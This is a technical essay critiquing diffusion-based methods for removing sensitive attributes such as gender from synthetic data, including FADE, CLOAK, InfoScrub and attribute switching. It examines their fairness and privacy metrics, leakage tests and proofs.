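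In the row without the query set, the entropy push is fully switched on, but the networks have not been trained on unfamiliar domains. On Adult, the result is slightly worse than with no entropy push. Lin and colleagues explain that a shift in the data can keep the sensitive-attribute classifier from recognising the attribute, which makes its guidance ineffective. That is plausible, but removing the query set also weakened the score model and the label classifier, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. On the other two data sets, the query set made little difference.

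All of these numbers measure decisions about real people, whose own records FADE never alters. A smaller gap shows that a classifier trained on the synthetic records treats men and women more alike. It doesn't show whether anyone could infer S from the synthetic records.

### A fairness score computed from averages

Lin and colleagues also propose a measure of the generated data itself. Let $\mu_{\text{gen}}$ be the average of the generated records, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ the averages of the two sensitive groups in the original data. Then

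$$D_{\text{fair}} = \Big|\,\lVert\mu_{\text{gen}}-\mu_0\rVert - \lVert\mu_{\text{gen}}-\mu_1\rVert\,\Big|.$$

The score is zero when the generated average is equally far from both groups. Lin and colleagues report that FADE has the lowest score of the fairness methods on all three data sets, and take this as further confirmation that it generates unbiased data.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the score. Suppose a generator places half its records exactly at the men's average and the other half at the women's. The overall average is then the midpoint, so the two distances are equal and $D_{\text{fair}}$ is zero. But anyone can still sort the records perfectly by checking which average each one matches.

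One does not need such an artificial generator to see the problem. Take the original data, untouched, with a share $\pi$ of women, and let $d$ be the distance between the two group averages. The overall average lies on the line between them, at a distance $\pi d$ from the men's and $(1-\pi)d$ from the women's, so

$$D_{\text{fair}} = |1-2\pi|\,d.$$

Real data with equal numbers of women and men would therefore get a perfect score without any debiasing. For a given set of groups, the score on unaltered data depends only on how evenly balanced the groups are.

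$D_{\text{fair}}$ can also be poor when the records reveal nothing about S. For example, a generator that always returns one record, identical to the men's average, has a $D_{\text{fair}}$ of $d$, the worst possible value.

Lin and colleagues also plot the white domain of Adult using linear discriminant analysis, which reduces each record to a single number, normally chosen so that groups differ on it as much as possible. The generated average again falls between the averages of the two groups, and the generated records spread over a wider range than the original ones. Lin and colleagues see the spread as a good sign that the generator goes beyond its training data. But if each generated record were ambiguous about S, the records should cluster between the groups, at least if the plotted direction separates the groups.

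### What the premise requires

The premise is about a classifier trained on debiased samples, but FADE uses one trained beforehand on ordinary records. A classifier that had learned to rely on beards would have no cues left to use in the beardless portraits, while one trained on those portraits could learn to use skin texture.

Roy and Boddeti train their classifier alongside the encoder, but still treat it as a stand-in for an unknown adversary. Once the encoder is trained, they freeze it, train a new adversary on its output and measure how much sensitive information that adversary recovers. They also note that entropy has a practical advantage because the encoder can increase it without access to the sensitive labels, although the classifier still needs those labels to learn.

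FADE does not update its guiding classifier on steered samples or train a new one afterwards to predict S from them. Either would be hard, because each synthetic record starts from noise and a chosen label such as "high income", and no step gives it a true gender. Lin and colleagues' notation for the generated data set includes a value of S for every record, but the sampler never assigns one. Redrawn portraits would not have this problem, since each one inherits a label from the person in the original.

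Even for a freshly trained classifier, the premise holds only when the groups are equally common. Suppose two thirds of the records belong to men and the records carry no trace of gender. A classifier trained on them would learn to give "man" a probability of two thirds for every record, since that is the best prediction. If a guiding classifier that is well calibrated for this mix returns one half instead, the record's features are twice as probable among women as among men. A sampler that aims for one half would therefore produce records that lean female. Balancing the training data or aiming for the groups' actual shares would easily fix this.

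Some researchers who train for uniform predictions do not consider them sufficient. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) uses entropy maximisation to keep ordinary attributes out of parts of a representation where they do not belong. It postulates that this is not enough for sensitive attributes, and tries to sanitise each observation relative to its nearest neighbours.

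### The same push in images

*Entropy-driven Sampling and Training Scheme for Conditional Diffusion Generation* (2022) uses entropy for the opposite purpose to FADE, to make generated images show their class more strongly. The paper observes that a noise-trained classifier can often recognise the class from a rough outline, after which its gradient fades and guidance stops working. The method uses the entropy of the classifier's prediction to detect this and scales the guidance back up.

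Several studies have steered images towards a classifier's uncertainty, although none aimed to hide a sensitive attribute. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) steered a diffusion model for handwritten digits until a classifier gave two digits, such as 3 and 7, about the same probability. They made a second batch by steering images so that two classifiers would give contradictory answers. Then they asked 246 people which digit each image showed.

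For about half of the images, the answers were almost unanimous. Each image had only about six viewers, so this is only limited evidence of wider agreement. An image that 90% of people read the same way would get six identical answers more than half the time. The entropy of one classifier, a small VGG network, had a rank correlation of 0.08 with the entropy of the human answers. Its uncertainty barely predicted which images people would disagree about, although the correlation may be understated because the collection was made up of difficult images. After the researchers trained the network further on human answers, the correlation rose to 0.74.

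Success depended heavily on the pair of digits. Wei and colleagues counted an image as a success if at least 80% of the answers named one of the two intended digits and each digit got at least 10%. More than 35% of the images passed for 1 and 7, but fewer than 3% for 7 and 8. This is presumably because there are natural shapes halfway between a 1 and a 7 for the sampler to find, and hardly any between a 7 and an 8.

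Faces may be closer to the first case. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to emotions. They steered a numerical summary of a face towards two emotions at once, used a second model to generate the face from it, and kept only images for which a classifier responded strongly to both emotions. They showed 1,678 such faces to people and kept the answers of 66 participants, about 13 per face. The great majority of the faces divided their viewers. So uncertainty guidance can produce faces that are ambiguous to people as well as to a classifier, and since androgynous faces exist, the same might work for gender. However, the faces appeared for only a fifth of a second, which makes any expression harder to read, and the correlation between one network's entropy and the viewers'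 was only 0.26 before further training. People can also miss traces that another network would detect.

*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether a classifier's uncertainty means that the information is missing from the image. The researchers wanted difficult training images for an object classifier. They gave a text-to-image model the name of a class, such as "school bus", and at each sampling step added the gradient of the classifier's entropy, computed on the clean-image estimate. Early in training, this produced buses in odd colours or in grey. Later, once the classifier could cope with colour, it produced unusual shapes and viewpoints. Throughout, the researchers trained the classifier on these images with the class names as the correct labels, so they hoped that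 the class information would survive the steering.

Accuracy on real photographs went up, which would not have happened if the entropy push had erased the class and made those labels useless. On a set of 100 classes, 400,000 images generated this way were as useful as 3 million ordinary synthetic ones. When the push became too strong, accuracy fell again. The researchers think this was probably because the sampler had begun to produce harmful outliers.

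Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also tracked the images that the classifier got wrong when they were added to the training set. The classifier gradually learned to label them correctly, perhaps only by memorising them. But earlier states of the same network, which had never trained on these images, also made fewer errors on them than the state that had guided their creation. Part of this difference comes from the selection, because the researchers chose exactly the images that the later state got wrong. Even so, a slightly different version of the same network could correctly classify some images that the guiding classifier could not.

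The text prompt kept pulling each of these images towards its class while the entropy push worked against it, but FADE generates its records without a prompt for S. Redrawing a real person's portrait is more like the school bus case, because the original keeps supplying the gender that the push is meant to hide.

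## Steering away from the attribute a person really has

A program that regenerates a real person's recording or portrait can use the person's true attribute, which FADE lacks. CLOAK, Yang and Ardakanian's system, receives the true gender as an input and steers away from it. They built CLOAK mainly for sensor data, such as readings from a phone's motion sensors. A fitness app needs to know whether the user is walking or jogging, but a network can also infer the user's gender from the same signal. CLOAK runs on the user's device and sends the app a synthetic recording in place of the real one.

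### Keeping one attribute and pushing away another

Let U be the attribute that the app is allowed to learn, such as the activity, and S the private one. CLOAK is a latent diffusion model, so it removes noise from a short numerical summary of the data rather than from the data itself. For phone recordings, the summary has 60 numbers. Sampling takes 50 steps, and then a decoder turns the summary back into a recording.

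The original recording enters through a separate encoder, which computes a code $z_U$ meant to describe only the activity. Yang and Ardakanian train this encoder by comparison. They take a recording, a second one of the same activity with code $z_U^+$, and several of other activities with codes $z_{U,j}^-$, and minimise

$$-\log \frac{e^{\,s(z_U,\,z_U^+)/\tau}}{e^{\,s(z_U,\,z_U^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\,s(z_U,\,z_{U,j}^-)/\tau}}.$$

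Here $s$ measures how similar two codes are, and the constant $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity count. The loss is low when walking recordings have codes close to one another and far from those for jogging. The pairing ignores gender, so the encoder often has to give a walking man and a walking woman nearly the same code, which discourages it from encoding gender. The argument assumes varied training data and only a weak correlation between U and S. In a test with spoken digits, the code's estimated information about the speaker's gender fell by about 67% from its early peak.

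At each step the sampler uses classifier-free guidance to strengthen the activity, and subtracts the gradient of a guiding classifier for S:

$$\text{score}_U(z_t) \;-\; w_S\,\nabla_{z_t} \log p(S\,|\,z_U, \hat z_0).$$

Here $S$ is the person's true class, $w_S$ is the strength of the push, and $\hat z_0$ is the clean estimate. Using this estimate allows the classifier to be trained on clean data only. Yang and Ardakanian call this method negated classifier guidance. A user who wants to hide weight instead of gender needs a new guiding classifier but can keep the same generator.

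### Why the push can overshoot

Suppose S has two values, and let $p$ be the guiding classifier's probability for the true one. The gradient of $\log p$ is $1-p$ times the gradient of the logit, so negated guidance pushes away from the true gender with strength $1-p$. The table compares this with the entropy push, both before weighting. A minus sign means a push towards the true gender.

| Probability of the true gender | Entropy push | Negated push |
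|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.61 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | −0.81 | 0.99 |

The entropy push stops at 50/50 and reverses beyond it, but the negated push continues in the same direction and is strongest when the classifier is already sure of the wrong gender. This is because Yang and Ardakanian express "not S" by dividing by $p$, a convention from earlier work on negated conditions. The probability of the other gender is $1-p$, and using that instead would give a push of strength $p$, which fades as the classifier becomes surer of the wrong gender.

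Only the generator's own score and a well-chosen $w_S$ limit the push away from the true attribute. For gender in faces, Yang and Ardakanian set $w_S$ to 0.5. With that setting, if the sampler followed its formula exactly, a face whose true gender the classifier assigns a 1% probability would get about ten times the weight of a face where that probability is 99%.

A recording that consistently suggests the wrong gender can still be used to identify the true one. Hajihassnai, Ardakanian and Khazaei (2021) showed this in *ObscureNet* with an older kind of generator. Their encoder compresses a recording into a code trained to contain no information about gender, and a decoder rebuilds the recording from the code and a gender label. When they always gave the decoder the opposite label, the accuracy of a probe trained on raw data fell from 93% to 17% on MotionSense, a set of phone recordings from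 24 people. They then gave an attacker a fifth of the altered recordings with the true labels. An adversarial probe trained on these got gender right 94.5% of the time.

They also tried feeding the decoder a random mix of the two labels. The probe trained on raw data then did about as well as guessing, but an adversarial probe was still right 79% of the time. The mix carried no information about the person's gender, so the adversarial probe must have relied on information left in the code.

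Because an accuracy of 0% is as revealing as one of 100% when there are two groups, Yang and Ardakanian measure privacy loss as the distance from chance in either direction. With $K$ groups it is

$$L_S = \big|\text{accuracy} - 1/K\big|.$$

Averaging a probe's accuracy across activities before measuring its distance from chance can hide a leak, because results above and below chance cancel. On MobiAct, another set of phone recordings, a gender probe had an overall accuracy of 54% against one of the simpler autoencoders that Hajihassnai and colleagues used for comparison. But its accuracy was 25% on walking and between 76% and 81% on the other activities. An attacker who reversed its answers for walking would be right about 78% of the time overall.

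### How much pushing is needed

Without the push, the sampler's only information about the person is the code $z_U$. If the code were independent of gender, everything generated from it would be too, by the data processing inequality. Adding the push would then create a leak, because the sampler uses the person's true gender to decide which way to push, so each recording would lean toward the opposite gender. The push is useful only for cancelling gender information that the code still contains, so its strength has to match the amount of that information. Even then, like the entropy push, it cannot remove gender information from features that the guiding classifier ignores.

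Yang and Ardakanian (2024), in *PrivDiffuser*, had already tested the same kind of steering in a diffusion model that works directly on sensor readings. Steering reduced the gender accuracy of a probe trained on raw data from 67.3% to 51.4% on MobiAct. On MotionSense, accuracy was already close to chance without steering and fell only from 51.3% to 50.0%. But Yang and Ardakanian chose the guidance weights to bring this probe close to chance, so its near-chance accuracy is partly a product of the tuning.

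They also trained a separate network to estimate the mutual information between the MobiAct recordings and gender, at several strengths of the push.

| Recordings | Estimated information about gender |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.683 |
| Altered, no push | 0.643 |
| Altered, strength 0.5 | 0.451 |
| Altered, strength 1.0 | 0.470 |
| Altered, strength 1.5 | 0.598 |
| Altered, strength 2.5 | 0.623 |

Past a certain strength, the leak grows again. Yang and Ardakanian explain that the altered recordings then start to contain information about the wrong gender. The figures appear to use natural logarithms, in which 1 bit is 0.693, so the raw recordings contain nearly all the information there is about gender. About two thirds of that information remains even at the best setting, where the leak is smallest.

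If the estimate were right, the leak would be severe. About 0.34 bits of uncertainty about gender would remain. With two groups, the best possible probe has an error rate of at most half that number, so it would be right at least 83% of the time. However, the estimating network can overestimate the leak if it memorises its examples. The experiment also used stronger guidance towards the activity than the main MobiAct test, and such guidance can bring gender information back. Still, this network, trained on altered recordings with their true labels, gave a much less reassuring result than the probe trained on raw recordings.

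### Testing CLOAK on phone recordings

The weakest test of CLOAK uses a probe trained only on raw data. The table gives the results on all five data sets.

| Data and private attribute | Accuracy on U, raw → altered | Distance from chance on S, raw → altered |
|---|---|---|
| MotionSense, gender | 97.5% → 97.2% | 43.5 → 0.02 points |
| MobiAct, gender | 98.9% → 98.2% | 47.5 → 0.06 points |
| MobiAct, weight (3 groups) | 98.9% → 98.2% | 58.4 → 0.14 points |
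| WiFi signals, weight (2 groups) | 97.8% → 95.4% | 49.1 → 0.18 points |
| Spoken digits, gender | 98.9% → 98.8% | 48.1 → 0.34 points |
| Faces, gender | 99.0% → 96.6% | 49.9 → 0.09 points |
| Faces, age (8 groups) | 99.0% → 84.2% | 87.4 → 20.4 points |

The permitted attribute mostly survives, which is impressive given how poorly the probe now predicts the private one. The smallest distances from 50% are partly a result of averaging. On MotionSense, the accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.56 points across five runs, so a typical run missed 50% by about half a point, and misses above and below cancelled in the average.

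Yang and Ardakanian then tried adversarial probes on MotionSense. A network of the same design, trained on altered recordings labelled with the true genders, was right 54.0% of the time. A Transformer, a more powerful type of network, with nearly three times as many parameters, reached 57.0%. Both designs get about 93% on raw recordings, so CLOAK removes most of the signal these probes can use. It does far better than ObscureNet's random labels, against which an adversarial probe reached 79%.

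The measured leak grows with the strength of the test, from 0.02 to 4 to 7 points, but it is unclear whether that growth is real. MotionSense has 14 men and 10 women, so if each contributes about the same number of recordings, always answering "man" is right about 58% of the time. The Transformer's accuracy varied by only 0.02 points between runs, as one would expect if it gave nearly every recording the same answer. A balanced error rate would settle whether it found any trace of gender, and it may have found none.

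The $1/K$ baseline can be misleading, as the spoken-digit data show. The probe's accuracy on accent, which CLOAK was not set to hide, stayed 47 points above that baseline. Yang and Ardakanian say this is mainly because the probe assigned most recordings to the most common accent.

The adversarial probes may also have been too weak. The smaller network was right on only 54.4% of its training recordings. Yang and Ardakanian see this difficulty in training as a sign that the information is gone. But they kept the training settings they had used for raw data, and an attacker could look for better ones.

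### Faces, and what a "user ID" is

For faces, Yang and Ardakanian use Adience, a public collection of phone photographs, shrunk to 80 by 80 pixels and converted to grey. The permitted attribute is a "user ID" with 33 values. When CLOAK hides gender, the gender probe's accuracy is 0.09 points from chance, and another network still identifies the ID correctly 96.6% of the time. Age is much harder to hide. When CLOAK hides it, the age probe picks the right group 32.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance, and accuracy on the ID drops to 84.2%.

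The conclusion that CLOAK keeps a face recognisable while removing its gender depends on each ID standing for one person, and an ID probably does not. *Age and Gender Estimation of Unfiltered Faces* (Eidinger, Enbar and Hassner), which introduced the Adience dataset, describes 26,580 images of 2,284 people from about 200 public albums on the photo-sharing site Flickr, or about 12 images per person. The 33 "subjects" in the CLOAK experiment have 19,975 images between them, or about 605 each. They are more likely to be Flickr accounts than individual people, and one account can contain pictures of a whole family.

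Yang and Ardakanian also estimate the mutual information between ID and gender at only 0.097. If every ID were one person, it would determine gender completely, and an attacker who recognised the person could look up their gender. With equal numbers of men and women, the mutual information would then be 0.69 in natural logarithms. So the 96.6% may reflect traits shared by the photographs in one account, and it is not good evidence that individuals remain recognisable.

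The gender probe's accuracy is also strangely high. On the raw photographs it was right 99.9% of the time on both gender and age, while the older system of Eidinger and colleagues was right 76% of the time on gender and 45% on age. Better networks must explain some of that gap, but Eidinger and colleagues also kept photographs from the same album out of both the training and test sets at once. Yang and Ardakanian split the images at random, so their probe could score well by recognising a person or an album from the training set. CLOAK's faces tend to have hairstyles and backgrounds from other people's photographs, which could lower such a probe's accuracy even if signs of gender remained.

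In all the examples of gender hiding that Yang and Ardakanian print, the probe assigns the altered face to the opposite gender. An average near 50% can therefore come from a mix of faces that switched gender and faces that did not, with few ambiguous ones. This could still be real removal. If half the men and half the women were switched at random, and nothing distinguished a switched man from an unswitched woman, no one could infer the original person's gender from the picture. Testing this requires a probe trained on altered faces with the true labels. Yang and Ardakanian trained such probes only on MotionSense, so the face results rest entirely on the weakest test.

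### An earlier image method that aimed at uncertainty

Wang, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *InfoScrub*, tried to make real portraits ambiguous before diffusion models became common. Their system first redraws a portrait $x$ with the attribute reversed, giving $\bar x$, and then blends the two:

$$x' = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\bar x.$$

A network chooses $\lambda$ for each pixel to make two attribute classifiers as uncertain as possible while keeping the picture realistic. Unlike a fixed guiding classifier, these classifiers are also trained on generated pictures. Wang and colleagues had found that a generator trained against a classifier that saw only real photographs could learn to fool it without fully removing the attribute. For example, it might erase only the bridge of a pair of glasses.

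Wang and colleagues tested the result on CelebA with a probe, a separate network trained on real faces. After the reversal step alone, the probe got gender right 3.7% of the time. They treat the lowest accuracy as the best outcome because they are measuring how well the reversal works. The reversal would fail badly as a way of hiding gender, since an attacker could reverse the probe's answers and be right 96% of the time.

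Blending does better, raising the entropy of the probe's predictions from 0.12 to 0.84 bits for men and from 0.23 to 0.86 bits for women, out of a maximum of 1. But the probe still favored the correct answer on average, giving "man" a probability of 62.0% for the men's portraits and 38.8% for the women's. An attacker who guessed "man" with those probabilities would be right 61.6% of the time, averaged over the two groups, so the total variation distance between the men's and women's portraits is at least 0.23. The true leak may be larger, because Wang and colleagues did not train a probe on the blended portraits.

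## Switching the attribute partway through sampling

FADE, CLOAK and InfoScrub all use a classifier to work out what to change. Attribute switching, a method from Choi and colleagues, does not. It starts generating an image as a member of one group and finishes it as a member of the other. There is no guiding classifier to fool, but the finished images may still differ between the groups.

### The algorithm

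The generator has to be conditional, meaning that it takes a group label as an input and estimates the score of images from that group. Sampling then goes as follows:

1. Start from random noise at step $T$, here 1,000.
2. Follow the score for group $s_0$, for example women, down to a step $\tau$.
3. From $\tau$ down to step 0, follow the score for group $s_1$, men.
4. Label the finished image $s_1$.

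An image labelled "woman" likewise starts as a man, so S is the group used to finish the image. The method needs no retraining and takes as many steps as ordinary sampling. With a text-to-image model, the user changes the prompt partway through.

Broad structure emerges early in sampling and detail emerges late, so the switched images should combine the outline of one group with the details of the other. When Choi and colleagues switched between "man" and "woman" in Stable Diffusion, the results included a woman with a moustache and a man in a pink dress. Such images still contain signs of gender, though the signs conflict.

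The timing matters because a generator can settle a feature quite suddenly. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, took 200 portraits of laboratory technicians from Stable Diffusion 2.1, added noise and then removed it again. After 80 steps of noise, over 80% of the portraits kept their original gender. After 84 steps, only about half did. *Blink of an eye* (2025) proves for a simple case, two bell-shaped groups, that the width of such a window does not depend on the number of dimensions. So a switch before the window might give mostly clear men, and one after it mostly clear women, with few ambiguous faces at any setting. (The technician prompt did not name a gender, so the timing could differ when the prompt does.)

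### Choosing when to switch

Choi and colleagues choose $\tau$ by comparing the two groups' scores. They define

$$D(t) = g^2(t)\big(\nabla_x \log p_t(x_t|s_0) - \nabla_x \log p_t(x_t|s_1)\big),$$

where $g(t)$ sets how fast the noising process adds noise at step $t$. Their theorem is that the switched images are independent of the attribute if

$$\int_0^\tau D(t)\,dt = \int_\tau^T D(t)\,dt.$$

Two runs that start from the same noise, one going from woman to man and the other from man to woman, illustrate why this might work. Before $\tau$, the difference between the scores drives the runs apart. After $\tau$, the labels are reversed, so the same difference brings them back together. If the two effects are equal, both runs end at the same image, so the label cannot be inferred from it.

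This would be right if the push at each step depended only on the time, but it also depends on the current image. The proof builds the switched path by joining the early part of an ordinary "woman" run to the late part of an ordinary "man" run. By step $\tau$, those two runs have reached different images. The real sampler continues from the "woman" run's image, where the score for "man" differs from the score along the ordinary "man" run. The same problem arises when the proof uses $D(t)$ to compare two separate runs, because $D(t)$ compares both scores at a single image $x_t$.

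If the proof's assumption held, both switched images would be the pixel-by-pixel average of the ordinary images of a woman and a man generated from the same noise. They would look like double exposures, which a good generator does not produce.

The theorem already fails for a single feature that follows a bell curve in each group. Let the feature have standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the two groups' averages lie one standard deviation either side of zero, so that a probe using it is right 84% of the time. The sampling equation then has an exact solution. The switched groups match on this feature only if the switch comes when

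$$\sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+3\sigma^2}}.$$

The theorem's condition instead gives $1/(1+\sigma)$. Both values are 0.5 at $\sigma = 1$. For a finer feature with $\sigma = 0.1$, the correct value is 0.985, but the theorem gives 0.909. At 0.909, a probe can still recover the label 72% of the time.

No single $\tau$ brings both features to chance. A switch at 0.5 brings the coarse feature to chance, but the fine one still predicts the label 81% of the time. At 0.985 the fine feature is at chance, but the coarse one now matches the group used at the start of sampling, so it predicts the label 83% of the time once the probe's answers are reversed. Real images may well have this problem, since Li and Chen found that Stable Diffusion settles a car's size and background before its colour.

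Choi and colleagues' search algorithm cannot avoid it either. $D$ has one component for every pixel value, so the theorem's condition amounts to thousands of equations with one unknown. The algorithm runs a single batch of images, records $D$ at each step and picks the $\tau$ that minimises

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i\le\tau} D_i - \sum_{i>\tau} D_i \Big\rVert.$$

Some step always gives the smallest value, even if that value is far from zero. With batches of 256, the search returned step 640 for race in the FairFace photographs and for both gender and heavy make-up in CelebA. The result was stable once the batch was large enough, so one such batch is enough to find the minimum. This does not show that the images generated at that step are independent of their labels.

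Another theorem in the same paper states that switched images follow the same distribution as the generator's ordinary ones. Its proof treats the switched and ordinary runs as being in the same state at $\tau$, although they reach it from different groups. If the theorem held for each label separately, switching would fail to hide gender, because switched "men" would be distributed exactly like ordinary men and their gender would be just as easy to recognise.

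### Results on faces

A method can work without a valid proof, so the experiments matter more. Choi and colleagues trained diffusion models on CelebA and on FairFace, where they used only the race labels "Black" and "White". They then trained ResNet18 probes, a standard small image network, to predict the label. They compared switching with ordinary sampling, with mixing, which gives the generator a blend of the two labels' codes, and with editing, which changes a finished image towards the other group. The table gives balanced error rates, where 50% is chance.

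| Images | Race: trained on generated, tested on real | Race: trained on real, tested on generated | Gender: trained on generated, tested on real | Gender: trained on real, tested on generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.5% | 15.1% | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| Editing | 14.4% | 21.2% | – | – |
| Mixing | 41.8% | 41.6% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Switching | 54.8% | 50.7% | 41.4% | 58.8% |

A probe trained on real photographs tests whether the usual signs of race or gender still match the labels. For race, its predictions on switched images had almost nothing to do with the labels. It assigned 62.6% of one group's images and 61.1% of the other's to the same race, which is why its error rates were 62.6% for the first group and 38.9% for the second.

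The 58.8% error rate for gender is evidence of leakage, because it means the total variation distance between the switched men and women is at least about 0.18.

### What training on generated images tests

Training a probe on generated images and testing it on real ones instead tests whether a model trained on these images learns to recognise race or gender in real people. Choi and colleagues take this test from *FairGAN*, where Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2018) argue that it is the only meaningful arrangement in practice, because people would train on the generated data and apply the result to real people. However, the classifiers in *FairGAN* predicted income and were meant to treat men and women alike, whereas Choi and colleagues' classifiers predict the sensitive attribute itself.

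That change matters. For comparison, Xu, Yuan and colleagues built a naive generator that imitated real census records but assigned gender at random. The difference between men's and women's rates of high income was only 0.0025 in its data, compared with 0.199 in the real records. Yet a linear classifier trained on this data and applied to real people still had a gap of 0.158, nearly as large as the 0.178 from real training data. FairGAN, which alters the records themselves, reduced the classifier's gap to 0.046. The naive generator would score almost perfectly on Choi and colleagues' test, since no classifier can learn to recognise gender from random labels.

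Low accuracy on real images can also mean the generator is poor. Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, use the same train-and-test arrangement to measure image quality, and list low variety, unrealistic images and mixed-up classes as possible causes of failure. Poor quality is probably not the main explanation here, because the switched images as a whole resemble the training photographs about as closely as ordinary generated images do.

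A more serious possibility is that the signs of the attribute remain but contradict one another. If switching works exactly as intended, every image labelled "man" has a woman's outline and a man's details, and every image labelled "woman" has the reverse. Anyone who knows this can read the label from either feature. A classifier trained on these images might learn to associate a woman's outline and a man's details with "man". In a real photograph, the outline and details agree, so the two rules cancel and the classifier has to guess. A probe trained on real photographs would have the same difficulty with switched images. Both tests could therefore give 50% accuracy even though the label can still be recovered perfectly from the images.

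Such a cancellation is easy to find by varying $\tau$. At $\tau = 0$ the switch never happens, so every image has the wrong label and a classifier trained on the set learns the attribute backwards. Judging by the 8.5% for ordinary images, its error on real faces would be about 91.5%. At $\tau = 1{,}000$ every label is right and the error is 8.5%. If the error changes gradually, it must pass 50% somewhere in between, whether or not the images there have lost the attribute. Choi and colleagues report that 640 is close to the value that looks fairest in this test, which is useful for tuning but is weak evidence of independence.

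### Whether the switched groups still differ

The direct test would train a probe on some switched images and test it on others. Choi and colleagues report accuracy only on the training images. It was 100% in most cases, including for the switched images, of which they used 6,400 per label. A ResNet18 could have memorised that many labels, or it could have found a real difference between the groups. Only accuracy on switched images outside the training set could distinguish these explanations, and neither the paper nor its appendix reports it. The appendix includes plots in which the groups overlap, but these reduce each image to two numbers.

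Choi and colleagues' check of image quality also bears on the question. They measured the Fréchet Inception distance (FID) from each set of generated images to real photographs of each group. FID compares the averages and covariances of a network's features, and is zero when they match. If switched images were independent of their labels, the two switched sets would be equally far from any given group of photographs, apart from sampling error.

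| Generated images | Distance to real women | Distance to real men |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary women | 7.0 | 66.0 |
| Ordinary men | 58.3 | 9.1 |
| Switched, woman to man | 8.5 | 58.5 |
| Switched, man to woman | 50.0 | 12.0 |

On CelebA, the switched images that start as women are at a distance of 8.5 from real women, while those that start as men are at 50.0. Both sets remain close to the group they started in, so the images are not independent of their labels. Choi and colleagues emphasise that switching moves the images closer to the other group, which is true but a much weaker result. The distances are hard to reconcile with the results of the probe trained on real photographs, which assigned only about 59% of the switched images to their starting group.

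The race results on FairFace are much closer to what independence requires. The two switched sets are at FID distances of 31.1 and 32.1 from photographs of one race, and 38.3 and 35.6 from photographs of the other. These distances are consistent with the probe's error rate of 50.7%, but FID can miss differences that do not affect the averages or covariances of its features.

Switching does seem useful for making training data. In another CelebA experiment, the generator received labels for smiling and gender, and Choi and colleagues switched only the gender. A classifier trained on the images recognised real smiles 88.1% of the time, against 88.4% with ordinary generated images. Accuracy on "male" fell from 93.0% to 55.7%. These accuracies are not adjusted for CelebA's unequal numbers of men and women, so chance is not exactly 50%. The smile result is not split by gender, so we don't know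 whether the smile classifier works equally well for men and women.

Later work has extended the method more than it has tested it. *FAROS* (Badaoui, Kharouiche and colleagues, 2025) adapts switching to networks of linked items, such as research papers that cite one another. It drops the rule of equal score differences and instead searches for a switching step that balances similarity to the original network against how evenly links form within and between groups. On one citation network, a version of the method reduced the equality-of-opportunity gap in link prediction from 14.5 to 4.3 points with almost no loss of accuracy. That gap measures whether predictions favour links within a group, so the result doesn't show whether a probe can recover an item's group. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026), which aims to match target shares,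 describes switching as a way to obscure or remove information about an attribute and cites Choi and colleagues' theory and experiments as support.

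## How an image can satisfy one classifier and keep the attribute

When a sampler steers with a gender classifier, the gradient points towards the small change that alters the classifier's output fastest. Removing a beard alters the output, but so can a faint pattern of brightness changes that no person would notice, and the pattern may require a much smaller change to the image. An image with such a pattern is an adversarial example, which the classifier scores as 50/50 even though people still see a man.

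### The cheapest change

An invisible change to an image can be enough to change a linear classifier's output. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 brightness values, each on a scale from 0 to 1 with 255 steps. Suppose the classifier's logit is a weighted sum of these values, and every weight is either +0.008 or −0.008. Moving each value one step in the direction that lowers the logit reduces it by about 6.2. For a portrait classified as "man" with 99.8% probability, this lowers the probability to about 50% without visibly changing the image.

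If another classifier also started at 99.8% and has weights of the same size as the first's but with unrelated signs, the changes to the portrait mostly cancel, and its logit typically moves by about 0.014. Even if 60% of the signs agree, the logit moves by only 1.2, and the second classifier's output is still 99.3%. Real networks are not linear, but they are often close to linear over such short distances.

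An image can satisfy even a highly accurate classifier and still keep the attribute. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, cite a proof that a network's gradients can change arbitrarily while its training loss and accuracy stay the same. Steering uses these gradients, although the classifier was trained only to give correct answers on photographs.

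Ho and Salimans likened classifier guidance to an adversarial attack. They argue that the comparison does not apply to their own classifier-free method, because its steps follow the difference between two outputs of the generator, and that difference is not generally the gradient of any classifier.

### What makes it likely during sampling

In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on clean photographs, to steer a generator towards the class "indigo bird". They tracked the classifier's loss at every step of a successful run and a failed run, and it fell to a low level in both. So a sampler can reach its target score without making the intended picture. Similarly, high entropy in a debiasing run may not mean that the sensitive attribute is gone.

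They attribute such failures to classifiers whose loss changes too steeply, and prove that noise limits the steepness. If a loss never exceeds some bound $C$ (for entropy, 1 bit), then its average over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a slope of at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}} \approx \frac{0.8\,C}{\sigma}.$$

A classifier trained on noisy images roughly learns this smoother average. To show the difference, Shen and colleagues started from a random background and followed a classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps, without a generator. This produced a recognisable goldfinch with a noise-trained classifier but not with the ordinary ResNet-50.

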